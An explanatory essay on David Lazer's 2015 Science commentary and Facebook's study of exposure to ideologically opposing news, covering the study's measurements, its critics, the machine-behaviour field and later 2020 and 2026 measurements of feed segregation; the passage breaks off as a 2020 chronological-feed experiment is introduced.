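# David Lazer's "The Rise of the Social Algorithm" and Facebook's 2015 study of exposure to opposing news

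## What the 2015 Facebook study measured and found

"The Rise of the Social Algorithm" is a two-page commentary by the political scientist David Lazer on programs that assess people, estimate what they want and customise each person's experience. *Science* published it in 2015, online on 7 May and in print on 5 June, alongside the study that prompted it, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic's *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic worked at Facebook and used the company's records to measure how much news from the other political side could have reached its users, how much did reach them, and how much they clicked on.

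Lazer is a University Distinguished Professor of political science and computer science, according to his Northeastern University profile, *David Lazer*. He works in computational social science, the study of social behaviour through large digital data sets, and focuses on misinformation and political communication.

The study concerns Facebook's News Feed, the list of posts users see when they open the site. Friends post far more than most people have time to read, so an algorithm ranks the posts. In 2013 Lars Backstrom, the engineering manager in charge of ranking, said that the median user had about 1,500 potential stories a day and that Facebook put about 300 of them in the feed, as Scientific American reported in *Why is THAT in my News Feed?*. The algorithm scored each post by estimating the user's interest from earlier reactions. Bakshy and his co-authors write that some of the inputs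 are how often the user visits Facebook, how much the user interacts with particular friends, and how often the user has clicked on links to particular websites. In a May 2015 essay for Noema, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci cited research in which 62% of participants did not know that their feed left out some of their friends' posts.

The political worry about ranking came from the internet activist Eli Pariser, who noticed that posts from his conservative friends were disappearing from his Facebook feed. He concluded that Facebook's software had learned his left-leaning tastes from the links he clicked. Goel (2013) retells the story in *Popping the Filter Bubble*. In a 2011 book Pariser called the result a filter bubble, a personalised selection of information from which algorithms have removed views the user disagrees with. In an echo chamber, by contrast, people hear only from the like-minded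 because of who they associate with. Pariser also worried that algorithms would push down news about important public matters, whichever side it favoured. The Facebook researchers did not set out to test that.

### How the researchers measured exposure

Earlier tests of the idea had relied on people's unreliable memories of what they had read or on browsing data from narrow groups. The 2015 study used Facebook's own logs, which had neither problem.

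The researchers examined how 10.1 million active US users who had declared a political ideology on their profiles interacted with shared news from 7 July 2014 to 7 January 2015. US users shared 7 million distinct web links during that period. To separate "hard" news (politics, national news, world affairs) from "soft" content such as sport, entertainment and travel, the researchers trained a support vector machine, a program that learns to classify items from labelled examples. It used single words and two- and three-word sequences, and classified about 13% of the links as hard news. The researchers kept only the 226,000 hard-news links that at least 20 users with a declared ideology had shared, so that they could estimate each story's political alignment with some accuracy.

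The study scored each news story by the politics of the people who shared it. Each person's declared ideology was converted to a number from -2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), and a story's alignment score was the average for everyone who shared it. In *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, Bakshy, Adamic and Messing (2015) give the example of a story shared by three liberals, one moderate and one conservative, which scores -2/5, or -0.4. Averaged by website, the scores were +0.80 for Fox News and -0.65 for the Huffington Post. News counts as cross-cutting when it is shared mostly by people on the opposite political side from the reader.

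The score describes a story's audience and doesn't measure its slant. In a response republished by Gizmodo, Pariser gave the example of a unicorn story that might slip through the study's hard-news filter. If conservatives happened to like unicorns, the story would count as conservative, even though unicorns aren't a partisan issue.

The researchers then counted potential exposures, exposures and selections. A potential exposure occurred whenever a user's friend shared a hard-news link, whether or not the link reached the user's feed. There were about 3.8 billion of these. An exposure occurred when the link appeared on the user's screen, which happened 903 million times, or about a quarter of the time. The exposure count therefore reflects how far people scrolled as well as how Facebook ranked the posts. A selection was a click, and there were 59 million. The authors concede that clicks are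 also an imperfect record of reading, because people can take in a headline and summary without opening the article.

On average, users clicked on 7% of the hard news in their feeds. Pariser found this figure distressingly small, but he misread it as the share of all clicks that went to hard news, which the study did not report.

### What happened to cross-cutting news at each stage

If people got their news from random Facebook users, close to half of it would come from the other political side. The table shows how the share of these cross-cutting stories in hard news falls from that level.

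| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends (potential exposure) | 24% | 35% |
| Seen in the News Feed (exposure) | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked on (selection) | 20% | 29% |

For the friends' stage the blog post has 23% and 34%, one point below the paper, presumably through rounding.

For liberals, by far the largest drop in exposure to opposing news comes from their friends. Homophily, the tendency of people to be connected to others like themselves, accounts for some of it, but liberals and conservatives were about equally homophilous. Among friends who declared an ideology, 20% of the median liberal's were conservative and 18% of the median conservative's were liberal. Liberals, however, had fewer friends who shared news from the other side.

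For ranking and clicking, the authors express the loss as a risk ratio, which divides the chance of an event in one group by its chance in another. Here, it divides the chance that a cross-cutting link appears on screen (or gets a click) by the same chance for a link consistent with the reader's own side. The authors report how far the ratio falls below 1, so their "5%" means a ratio of about 0.95.

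The blog post's rounded figures for conservatives are enough to check the method. Cross-cutting links made up 34% of the hard news their friends shared, 33% of what they saw and 29% of what they clicked. Suppose the friends of some conservatives shared 100,000 hard-news links, 34,000 cross-cutting and 66,000 consistent, and 24,000 of these appeared on screen, which is about the study's overall rate. If 33% of those were cross-cutting, readers saw 7,920 cross-cutting links and 16,080 consistent ones. A cross-cutting link therefore had a 23.3% chance of appearing, and a consistent link a 24.4% chance. The ratio is 0.96, a shortfall of about 4%; the published figure, from unrounded data, is 5%. If readers then clicked on 1,600 of the links they saw, 29% of them cross-cutting, they clicked on 464 of the 7,920 cross-cutting links (5.9%) and 1,136 of the 16,080 consistent ones (7.1%). The ratio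 is 0.83, and the shortfall of 17% matches the published one.

For liberals, the published losses are 8% at ranking and 6% at clicking, and the arithmetic fits less closely. Going from 22% seen to 20% clicked implies a shortfall of about 11% at the clicking stage, nearly double the published 6%. Rounding could just about account for the gap, but an adjustment probably explains more of it. People click less on links further down the feed, so the researchers estimated the click figure with position held constant.

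Adjusting for position makes sense if the aim is to isolate people's preferences, but it leaves a gap between the study's two figures. The ranking figure measures only whether a link appeared on screen, and the click figure is adjusted for where it appeared. If ranking tended to put cross-cutting links lower among the links a user did see, neither figure includes the clicks lost as a result. It is hard to tell from the critics how much position affects clicks, because they described the same chart in the study's supplement quite differently. Tufekci saw a precipitous drop. The media researcher Christian Sandvig, in the Social Media Collective's *The Facebook "It's Not Our Fault" Study* (2015), wrote that a link at the top was about 10–15% more likely to get a click than one in fortieth place.

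Among users whose friends had shared at least one story from each side, 96% saw at least one cross-cutting story and 99% saw at least one consistent with their views. Fifty-four percent clicked on a cross-cutting story, compared with 87% who clicked on one from their own side. These figures do not suggest that users were sealed off from opposing news. Pariser accepted that the effect of ranking was smaller than he would have guessed, but he thought it was too close in size to the effect of people's own avoidance of opposing views to dismiss.

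### Whether choices outweighed the algorithm

The researchers concluded that individual choices "more than algorithms" limit exposure to challenging content, and headline writers repeated that conclusion. *Wired*, for example, ran "Facebook Echo Chamber Isn't Facebook's Fault, Says Facebook."

The claim is that people's own choices reduce their exposure to cross-cutting news more than ranking does. Whether the figures support it depends on which users are counted and what counts as a choice. If only clicks count, the claim holds for conservatives, with a 17% reduction from clicking and 5% from ranking. It also holds for the two groups pooled. In the blog post's figures, cross-cutting news falls from 29.5% of what friends shared to 28.5% of what people saw, and then to 24.9% of what they clicked on. Facebook's press summary gives the middle figure as 28.9%, which would make the effect of ranking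 even smaller. The claim fails for liberals because, as Pariser pointed out, the reduction was 8% from ranking and 6% from their own clicking.

The claim is true of both groups only if friendships count as choices. Facebook's press summary openly counted them, naming "the friends you choose" alongside the content people click on. Applying the arithmetic of the worked example to the step from random sharers to friends gives a loss of around 60% for liberals and around 20% for conservatives, which is enough to make the claim true of both.

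But it is a stretch to call this a choice about news. According to the study, Facebook ties mostly reflect school, family, social activities and work. Few people form such ties because of the articles someone posts. Facebook also influences who befriends whom, because its software suggests friends. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing conceded that the line about choices and algorithms had ignored the possible influence of friend-recommendation systems and dismissed how far a site's interface shapes what people do on it. Sandvig had a more basic objection, that ranking and choice operate in sequence and so cannot be traded off against each other.

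The authors had already softened the wording before the paper reached print. The early online text, which The Journalist's Resource quotes in *Does Facebook drive political polarization?*, gave individual choice "a larger role" in limiting exposure. The June version describes individual choice only as limiting exposure "further".

The summary that *Science* attached to the paper gives different figures from the paper's text. According to the summary, people encountered roughly 15% less cross-cutting content because of ranking and clicked through to 70% less of it. In the text, which is the version to use, the losses are 5–8% for ranking and 6–17% for clicking.

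### Who was in the sample

The main dispute in May 2015 was over the study's 10.1 million users. The paper's main text describes them as active US users who report their ideology, but the selection rules appear only in the supplement. Sandvig listed four: users had to be 18 or older, log in at least four days in seven, have interacted with at least one hard-news link, and have declared an ideology that the researchers could interpret. The sociologist Eszter Hargittai quoted the supplement's percentages. Only 9% of adult US users declared a political affiliation, and the researchers could place 46% of those on their scale. That leaves about 4% of users, and the login rule also removed roughly 30% of users.

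Hargittai (2015) objected to how the study selected its subjects, as well as to the small percentage. In *Why doesn't Science publish important methods info prominently?*, she argued that a study of how people engage with political news should not select its subjects by anything related to their engagement with politics, and that people who state their politics on a profile page probably differ from everyone else in that engagement. She also objected to a phrase in the early online version, where the authors wrote that they "conclusively establish" their result "on average in the context of Facebook". The printed sentence begins with "Within the population under study here".

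*Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), a reply published later that month, reported that 25% of active US adults, or 10.1 million people, report an identifiable ideology. The researchers had chosen this group because many of the important questions about echo chambers and filter bubbles concern people who hold declared views and regularly come across political news.

The same 10.1 million people can be both 4% of all adult users and 25% of active adults because the second group is much smaller. The 25% implies about 40 million active adults. The 4% implies about 250 million adult users, roughly the entire adult population of the United States, so that total presumably includes a great many dormant or duplicate accounts. The threshold for "active" was high. The study's breakdown by login days starts at 105, which is four days in seven over the six months, and the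 hard-news rule may have narrowed the 40 million further. The 4% is therefore the better measure of how unusual these people were among everyone with an account, since the 25% compares them only with heavy users.

The sample was not representative. Among active users, 30.6% of men and 21.9% of women declared an ideology. The rate was 26.7% among the most frequent visitors and 18.9% among the less frequent. In their reply, the researchers said it was plausible that their subjects were also more interested and active in politics. They wrote that, without further work, the data were not appropriate for estimates about the whole US public, people without strong opinions or people not on Facebook.

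The study counted nearly everyone in the group it covered, frequent Facebook users who declared their politics, and its comparison of one stage with the next is a sound description of that group in late 2014. Applying its figures to the average user requires a guess about how that user differs. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found that people in the sample with weaker declared affiliations had more cross-cutting news at every stage, from what their friends shared to what they clicked on. If that pattern extends to people who declare no affiliation, the published figures understate how much opposing news the typical user saw.

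## Lazer's argument that algorithms and users shape exposure together

Lazer's commentary is mainly about the kind of system that produced the study's figures and how long those figures would stay accurate. He did not dispute the figures themselves.

*The Rise of the Social Algorithm* (Lazer, 2015) explains what a social algorithm is by comparing Google in 2015 with an earlier version. Early Google ranked websites by the links between them, so everyone who typed the same query got the same list. Lazer calls this "algorithmic Fordism", after Henry Ford's Model T, which was sold only in black. By 2015 Google was adjusting its results to each person's past searches and location. This often helps, because someone looking for pizza in Peoria, Illinois, has no use for a restaurant in Manhattan.

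Lazer thought personalisation might be less benign in politics. He took his standard from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who had described the salons of Paris as a public space for debate. People argued intensely there, and ideas spread from one conversation to the next until they formed a wider discussion. Lazer saw many of the same qualities in Facebook. He thought that if ranking kept opposing views apart, it could increase polarisation and make it harder to build a shared idea of the common good.

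### Why the code would not give the answer

Facebook's researchers worked out the effect of their own company's algorithm from six months of user data. Lazer argues that they would have learned little from looking at the code. One reason is that these programs had become too complex for any one person to understand fully. His main reason is that the algorithm and its users produce the effect together. He calls the resulting patterns "emergent", meaning that they appear only when the program runs on real people's behaviour.

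A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a conservative's friends share 100 news stories a day, 50 from a conservative website and 50 from a liberal one, and her feed has room for 20. On the first day she sees ten from each. She always clicks on 30% of the conservative stories she sees and 20% of the liberal ones. After the first day, the algorithm divides each day's 20 places between the two websites in proportion to her clicks the day before. The table gives the losses for liberal stories relative to conservative ones, calculated as in the study.

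| Day (hypothetical) | Liberal stories among the 20 | Loss at ranking | Loss at clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 33% |
| 2 | 8 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 6 | 56% | 33% |
| 4 | 5 | 70% | 33% |
| 5 | 3 | 80% | 33% |

The rule in this example contains no political criteria. If a reader clicked on both websites equally often, it would keep the feed evenly split.

Facebook's ranking learned from users' clicks, but something must have limited how much this feedback reduced exposure to opposing news. Facebook was already ranking posts this way in 2013, yet in late 2014 the study's heavy users still saw nearly as large a share of opposing news as their friends had posted. This may be because ranking also depends on many signals that have little to do with party.

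The loop may also affect what friends share. Nathan Jurgenson, a sociologist who worked for Snapchat, argued in The Society Pages that ranking makes users compete to be seen. In his account, a post that gets few likes reaches fewer people, and the user who shared it learns to share less of that kind. If he is right, ranking affects even the stories that the study counted as potential exposure. He gave no measurements, so it is hard to know how large this effect is.

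Twitter provided a good test of Lazer's claim about code on 31 March 2023, when it published part of the program behind its feed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained that the program learns how to rank tweets from records of how users engaged with earlier ones. Twitter could not release those records, or the models it had trained on them, without violating users' privacy. Narayanan adds that two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, thought outsiders would probably still have to audit the system even if they had the data and the missing parameters.

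The release did show some of Twitter's priorities. By Messing's account of the documentation, a reply counted for as much as 27 retweets. The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. This did not necessarily multiply their audience by the same amount, because reach depends on how users respond, and Narayanan points out that only Twitter could have measured it. Outsiders can therefore learn something about a company's aims from its code, but much less about the code's effects. The version that X, formerly Twitter, released in January 2026 gives them less of this information. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, it has no hand-engineered features and relies on a model that analyses users' engagement history.

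### A modest effect that could grow

Lazer concluded that ranking filters news by ideology, but only modestly compared with people's choices of friends and of what to read. He wrote that "the deliberative sky is not yet falling," but he still saw some cause for concern. The small effect could grow large if the algorithm or people's behaviour changed.

Lazer saw a commercial reason why Facebook might add ideology to the features its algorithm considers. People click less on opposing news, so removing stories that users would dislike could improve engagement. The Facebook study's figures suggest that the gain would be small. Showing conservatives only like-minded hard news would raise their clicks on hard news by about 6%, and doing the same for liberals would raise theirs by a little over 1%. Both estimates assume that readers would click on the replacement stories as often as on the like-minded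 stories they already saw. Clicks are also only one kind of engagement. The political scientist Diana Mutz told the New York Times, in a remark that the Social Media Collective reproduces, that people who are really into politics look at the other side's material too, sometimes to mock it or argue against it. Facebook might get fewer comments from them if it removed that material.

Lazer's other example was already under way. On 21 April 2015, more than three months after the study's data ended, Facebook announced three changes to the News Feed. Eulenstein and Scissors (2015), in *Balancing Content from Friends and Pages*, describe them:

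- People who run out of posts may now see several in a row from the same source.
- Posts by "the friends you care about" move higher up.
- Notices that a friend has liked or commented on something move lower down or disappear.

Lazer accepted that the aims were benign, but he worried that the friends Facebook judged a user to care about would also tend to share the user's politics. There is some support for this in the Facebook researchers' own blog post, where Bakshy and colleagues cite a 2012 paper which found that much of the information people see and share comes from weak ties, the friends they interact with less often. People are more likely to differ from these friends than from close ones. Moving close friends' posts up the feed leaves less room for posts from weak ties.

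Facebook went further in the same direction in January 2018, when it gave more prominence to posts shared by people close to the user. Shaw, in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, treats that update as a natural experiment. Shaw estimates the network's homophily from how strongly sharing in one political group predicts what other groups see, and finds that homophily rose by 117%. Yet the news in people's feeds became slightly less like-minded, because the update also cut back posts from publishers' own pages. But when people reacted to the stories they saw, they favoured their own side's more than before. Shaw's explanation is that people share partisan news more freely when they expect their audience to approve.

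Shaw's estimates support only part of Lazer's guess, since the network became more like-minded and the feed did not. They are stronger evidence for his larger argument that algorithms and users shape exposure together. If the estimates are right, a change in the algorithm changed what people chose, and the 2015 study's method would have counted much of the effect as individual choice.

### What the study left open

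Lazer listed questions that the study had not tried to answer, including whether ranking favours some voices over others. Advertisers are an obvious case. According to the study's supplement, which Jurgenson quotes, sponsored content often took the second position in the feed, and these links seemed to match viewers' ideology more closely. The researchers left the matter for later work.

Another question was whether light subjects crowd out public issues, which Lazer called "pets over politics". In Noema, Tufekci recalled that her Facebook feed in August 2014 was full of the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity drive, while protests were growing in Ferguson, Missouri. Many of her friends were posting about Ferguson on both Facebook and Twitter, but she saw those posts only on Twitter. One person's recollection cannot show how common the problem was, but August 2014 falls within the study's six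 months. The study could not have detected such an effect, because the cross-cutting share would have stayed the same even if ranking had removed half of the hard news from each side.

A third question is whether Facebook helps or hinders discussion between parties. It may never have a definite answer, because researchers would need to compare Facebook with life before it, and Lazer points out that nobody has data of similar quality for that period. The study's starting point, news from random users, is a statistical benchmark, not a description of how people used to get their news. Bakshy and colleagues end with a weaker comparison, writing that people meet more opposing views on social media than they would in "the digital reality envisioned by some". Sandvig joked that Facebook could advertise itself as better than one speculative dystopian future.

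### Whether anyone can compare ranking with choice

Lazer's conclusion that ranking matters less than choice is in tension with his point about emergence. Comparing the two requires separating their effects, and he had just explained why that is difficult.

Sandvig objected to weighing ranking against choice because of this difficulty. In a footnote, he described the algorithm and user as a coupled system with at least two feedback loops, so he thought it unhelpful to measure an "amount" for each. He compared the study to one of coal miners who smoke, where it makes little sense to excuse the cigarettes because mining is more dangerous, when the same people are exposed to both. The made-up example above has the same problem, since all of the loss comes from clicking on the first day and most comes from ranking by the third, although neither the reader nor the rule has changed.

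Ingram (2015) reports in *Facebook ‘filter bubble’ study raises more questions than it answers* that Tufekci said the Facebook study made the worst "apples to oranges comparison" she had seen recently. She also thought the decline in clicks further down the feed showed how much power Facebook had through placement alone, even over stories it did not hide.

She also argued that Facebook is responsible for what its ranking does. She imagined a manufacturer whose washing machines destroy one garment in thirteen, which is the study's figure for liberals. The manufacturer would still be at fault even if research showed that people also give their clothes away. People have always preferred agreeable news, she argued, but Facebook designs its ranking and changes it constantly. It also decides which reactions to count, and in 2015 it had a "like" button but no "dislike" button. Sandvig similarly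 complained that the researchers described the algorithm as if it were a natural process such as convection. Lazer's word "emergent" could lead readers to the same mistake. Even if no engineer intended a pattern, the company can measure it and change the ranking.

I think the critics are right about cause and responsibility, but Sandvig goes too far in ruling out any comparison. For conservatives, multiplying the study's ratios of 0.95 at ranking and 0.83 at clicking gives about 0.79. An opposing story that a friend had shared was therefore roughly 21% less likely to end in a click than a like-minded one, and most of that loss came at the click. This fairly describes where stories dropped out for that algorithm and those users. Researchers can repeat the measurement to see whether the losses grow, and they would notice if ranking began to hide most opposing news. They cannot use it to work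 out what people would read if Facebook turned ranking off. The Facebook team seems to have recognised this. In *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research*, they listed how ranking and interface changes affect which news people select as an open question, and said that many such questions call for experiments.

Lazer's wording partly allows for the sequence, since he writes of what people choose to read "given the curation". But he also counts friendships among people's choices, as the Facebook researchers did, so Messing's 2023 concession about friend recommendations and interface design applies to Lazer's verdict too. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing named People You May Know and its equivalents for pages and groups. These systems influence which posts are available before the News Feed ranks anything. He also wrote that his dissertation had found that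 interfaces had quite a substantial effect. He now thought that algorithms might play an important role in exposure, and that he should have emphasised this more in his earlier work.

### The new field

Lazer writes that filtering is older than computers, and that friendships, newspapers and organisational rules have all produced filter bubbles. People's friends have always tended to resemble them, and newspapers have always had to choose some stories over others, partly for financial reasons. Organisations have standard operating procedures, which people can apply as thoughtlessly as a machine.

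Lazer still wanted a new field, because different systems of rules can behave differently over time and raise different moral questions. He did not spell out these differences, but some are easy to see. A newspaper's critics can buy the same edition as everyone else, whereas each Facebook user has a different feed. An editor also doesn't rearrange the front page for each reader based on what they looked at yesterday. Lazer asked researchers to study "the interplay of social and computational code", meaning how human rules and habits interact with software.

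Four years later, Lazer and 22 co-authors proposed a field of this kind in *Nature*. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) argued that scientists should study intelligent machines as biologists study animals, by observing what they do in their surroundings. The computer scientists who build such systems usually test whether the systems perform a task well. Few are trained in social scientists' methods for studying behaviour, and social scientists often lack technical knowledge of how the systems work.

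The framework comes from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, who asked four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism triggers it, how the individual acquires it, what function it serves, and how it evolved. For a news feed, the first two questions concern the signals that affect ranking and what the system has learned from users' clicks. The third concerns the company's incentives. Rahwan and colleagues note that a site that maximises engagement may create filter bubbles, but one that doesn't may go out of business. The fourth concerns old design choices that survive in later systems.

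Rahwan and colleagues proposed studying single machines, groups of machines, and people and machines together. Lazer's 2015 call most closely matches the work on people and machines. They wanted researchers to examine both directions of influence at once, because people use algorithms to make decisions and those decisions then train the algorithms. Some laboratory experiments already existed, but they saw an urgent need to study these loops in ordinary life. They also repeated Lazer's warning that source code may be a poor guide to what a system will do. They were clearer than Lazer about responsibility, which they assigned to the people behind a machine, just as a dog's owner is responsible if the dog bites a passer-by.

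The 2019 proposal is broader than Lazer's article. It also covers driverless cars, trading programs, robots and weapons, so the social algorithm is only one of its many subjects. Lazer compared algorithms with newsrooms and office rules, but the proposal mostly compares machines with animals and largely drops his interest in how software differs from the human filters that came before it. *Human-machine social systems* (2024), a review that extends the machine-behaviour approach, is closer to his original concern. It treats people and machines as a single social system, whose collective results researchers cannot necessarily deduce from what each individual prefers or does.

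## What later measurements of Facebook showed

In his reading of the 2015 study, Lazer claimed that ranking only modestly reduced the opposing news people saw and that this could change. Later data can test both claims. Lazer co-wrote the first large test, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023). It repeated the stage-by-stage measurement during the 2020 US election with aggregated data on 208 million American users, about 20 times as many as in 2015.

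### The 2020 measurement

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes the data, which run from 1 September 2020 to 1 February 2021 and cover about 640,000 political news articles from 35,000 websites. Users did not have to declare their politics this time. Each had an estimated ideology score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.35 or below as liberal and 0.65 or above as conservative. This addresses much of the 2015 complaint about an unusual sample, but it relies on software's estimate of what people believe.

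The researchers counted each article's audience at the same three stages as in 2015, but the last stage now included reactions, comments and reshares as well as clicks. They also added links from Pages (public profiles that users follow) and Groups (forums that users join) to the links that friends shared.

The researchers summarised each stage with a segregation index, which the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro had used in 2011 to compare news audiences. The calculation starts with the conservative share of each website's audience, leaving out people in the middle. The index is the average of that share across everything conservatives saw, minus the average across everything liberals saw:

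S = Σ (Cᵢ/C) × Cᵢ/(Cᵢ + Lᵢ) − Σ (Lᵢ/L) × Cᵢ/(Cᵢ + Lᵢ)

Here Cᵢ and Lᵢ are the numbers of conservatives and liberals in the audience of website i, and C and L are the totals across all websites. The index is 0 if both groups see the same mix of websites and 1 if they have no websites in common. The same formula works for individual articles.

The index stayed around 0.35 for websites whose links appeared in people's feeds, so conservatives saw news from websites whose audiences were, on average, 35 percentage points more conservative than those of the websites liberals saw. González-Bailón and colleagues reported that segregation was high and that it increased from potential exposure to exposure, and again to engagement.

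A substantial part of the news on Facebook had an exclusively conservative audience, and no comparable part had an exclusively liberal one. Most of the stories that Meta's outside fact-checkers had rated false were in the part with the conservative audience.

News from Pages and Groups was much more segregated than news from friends. Lazer told Northeastern Global News that Pages and Groups were responsible for much of the segregation, more so than sharing between users. People may befriend a cousin or a colleague regardless of politics, but they have less reason to follow a political Page they disagree with. The 2015 study excluded Pages and Groups, the most one-sided sources of news on the site.

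### Whether ranking increased segregation

The reported increase at the ranking stage seemed to contradict the 2015 finding of a small effect, or to show that the effect had grown. Messing, who co-wrote the 2015 study, disputed it in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023). He pointed out that the increase appears when the researchers compare whole websites. When they compare individual articles, segregation is higher at both stages but does not differ meaningfully between what people could have seen and what they saw.

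Messing preferred the comparison by article because many websites carry material from both sides. Measuring by domain counts a conservative YouTube video and a liberal one as the same source, and YouTube and Twitter were among the 100 most-viewed domains in the study. González-Bailón and colleagues had warned that measuring by domain would probably understate segregation, "perhaps substantially".

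A mixed website can produce an increase that isn't there for articles. In a made-up example, four items each have a 90–10 partisan audience. Two of them are YouTube videos, and ranking halves their audiences but leaves the other two items' audiences unchanged.

| Item (hypothetical) | Could see it: conservatives, liberals | Saw it: conservatives, liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Article on a conservative website | 90, 10 | 90, 10 |
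| Article on a liberal website | 10, 90 | 10, 90 |
| Conservative YouTube video | 90, 10 | 45, 5 |
| Liberal YouTube video | 10, 90 | 5, 45 |
| **Segregation index by item** | **0.64** | **0.64** |
| **Segregation index by website** | **0.32** | **0.43** |

Measured by item, the index does not change, because nine-tenths of what conservatives see comes from their own side both before and after ranking. Measured by website, the index rises, even though the ranking in this example treats liberal and conservative videos identically. YouTube's audience is evenly split, which brings the index closer to zero, but this effect is weaker after ranking because YouTube makes up half of the potential audience and only a third of the actual one.

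Whether this happened on Facebook is less certain. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing offered several guesses about why links to mixed websites might rank lower. One is that Facebook's own videos load faster than YouTube's, and another is that Facebook may have demoted more material from mixed sites as spam or misinformation.

González-Bailón and Lazer replied in the same issue of *Science*. They argued that the overall figure for articles hides real effects that run in opposite directions. Ranking increased segregation in news from friends and Pages but greatly reduced it in news from Groups, which they could not explain. Messing had called the increases "traces", and they answered that the differences were substantial and statistically significant. Messing thought the small increase for friends' posts was more or less consistent with what he had found in 2015.

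The two sides also disagreed about the 10% of users who engaged most with political content. González-Bailón and Lazer wrote that, for most of the period, ranking increased segregation in this group even when measured by article. Messing saw only a hint of an increase. The group matters for the comparison with the 2015 study because that study covered frequent visitors who declared their politics, and they were probably more like these users than like the average American on Facebook.

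González-Bailón and Lazer also argued that Messing had ignored a separate measure of how far stories divide into those with heavily liberal audiences and those with heavily conservative ones, which they call polarisation. Polarisation rose after ranking, whether they counted by website or by article, and the cluster of stories with uniformly conservative audiences grew.

Messing is right about the main claim. The paper's abstract says without qualification that segregation increases from potential to actual exposure, but when measured by article, the better unit, it did not increase overall. The reply does show that the ranking algorithm was not neutral, because it separated audiences in one part of the site and mixed them in another, even if the average change was close to zero. But a large reduction in segregation in Groups is weak evidence for the increase the paper reported.

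In the paper's charts, Messing also noticed a change from the 2015 study. In 2014, ranking slightly reduced how much opposing news conservatives saw. In 2020, conservatives saw more liberal content in their feeds than their sources shared, and ranking seemed to move both liberals' and conservatives' feeds towards liberal content. He suspected that conservative posts more often broke Facebook's rules, or came close enough for the company to demote them. If so, part of the change reflects efforts against misinformation, and it would be odd to conclude that liberals were now in a filter bubble.

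### How much of the gap is already in the feed

Both of these studies classify a story by its audience. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) scored the text instead, so Pariser's unicorn story would not count as conservative no matter how many conservatives shared it. They hired two expert raters to place articles on a left–right scale, then used 3,033 of the rated articles to train a language model to do the same. The model scored the headlines and text of about a million political articles, with the outlets' names hidden. The 100 most-visited US news outlets had published these articles in 2019. On rated articles not used in training, the model's scores correlated at 0.76 with the raters' average.

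Braghieri and colleagues combined the scores with Facebook's counts of views, clicks and shares. Their polarisation index is the average slant of the articles Republicans clicked on, minus the average for Democrats, divided by the length of the scale. The gap between the two averages was 0.78 points on a five-point scale, which gives an index of 0.16. This gap is 89% of the distance between the average *New York Times* article and the average Fox News article.

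When the researchers gave every article its outlet's average score, the index fell to 0.10. Outlet averages miss the differences between articles from the same outlet, which account for about 70% of the variation in slant. For example, a Democrat and a Republican may both click on the *New York Times* but read different columnists. This finding supports Messing's general argument against measuring by website, using a quite different kind of data. It can't settle his dispute over ranking, because the Facebook counts don't show which articles people could have seen but didn't.

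The 0.16 cannot be compared with the 0.35 from 2020. A segregation index measures whether two groups read different things, while Braghieri and colleagues' index measures how much the slant of their reading differs. If Democrats and Republicans lived in different towns and read only neutral local news, their reading would be completely segregated but not at all polarised.

For all the articles that appeared in people's feeds, whether or not they clicked on them, the index was 0.13. This is 83% of the index for clicks, so most of the gap would have remained if people had clicked at random on what they saw. The 83% includes the effects of people's friends, the Pages they follow and the ranking, so it is not the algorithm's share alone, and it does not show that the 2015 study had the balance between algorithms and choices backwards.

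The 2015 figures show that liberals' and conservatives' feeds can differ almost as much as their clicks even when ranking adds little to the difference. Conservative stories made up 20% of the hard news that liberals clicked on and 71% of what conservatives clicked on, a gap of 51 percentage points. The gap in their feeds was 45 points, or 88% of the gap in clicks. The gap in what their friends had shared was already 41 points, so ranking added only four.

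Braghieri and colleagues separately estimated how much friends contribute to polarisation in exposure. They combined the political mix of people's friends from the 2015 study with the average slant of what liberals, moderates and conservatives shared in 2019, to calculate what feeds would look like if they only reflected friends' posts. Those feeds would have 60% of the actual polarisation. The researchers treat this figure as a minimum, because the calculation assumes that a liberal's conservative friends share the same articles as conservatives in general, when they probably share milder ones. The friendship data are also old, and come only from people who had declared their politics. They describe the exercise as "a back-of-the-envelope benchmark, not a causal decomposition". The remaining 40% includes the effect of Pages, so it can't all be attributed to the algorithm.

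They also had browsing records for a panel of registered voters, which allow a comparison with reading outside social media. The gap in slant between Republicans and Democrats was 0.52 points when they reached a news site through social media and 0.50 when they started from an outlet's homepage, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People who pick their own news sites seem to end up about as far apart as those who arrive through social media. Among homepage readers, the gap came from choosing different outlets, while social media readers also read differently slanted articles from the same outlet, although the evidence for that is weaker.

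### Turning the ranking off

None of these measurements can show what people would have seen under a different system, because that requires changing the feed. The political scientist Andrew Guess and his co-authors changed it in an experiment during the 2020 election, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). From late September to late December, the researchers gave a random group a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while the others kept the ranked one. Participants also answered up to five surveys about their political views.

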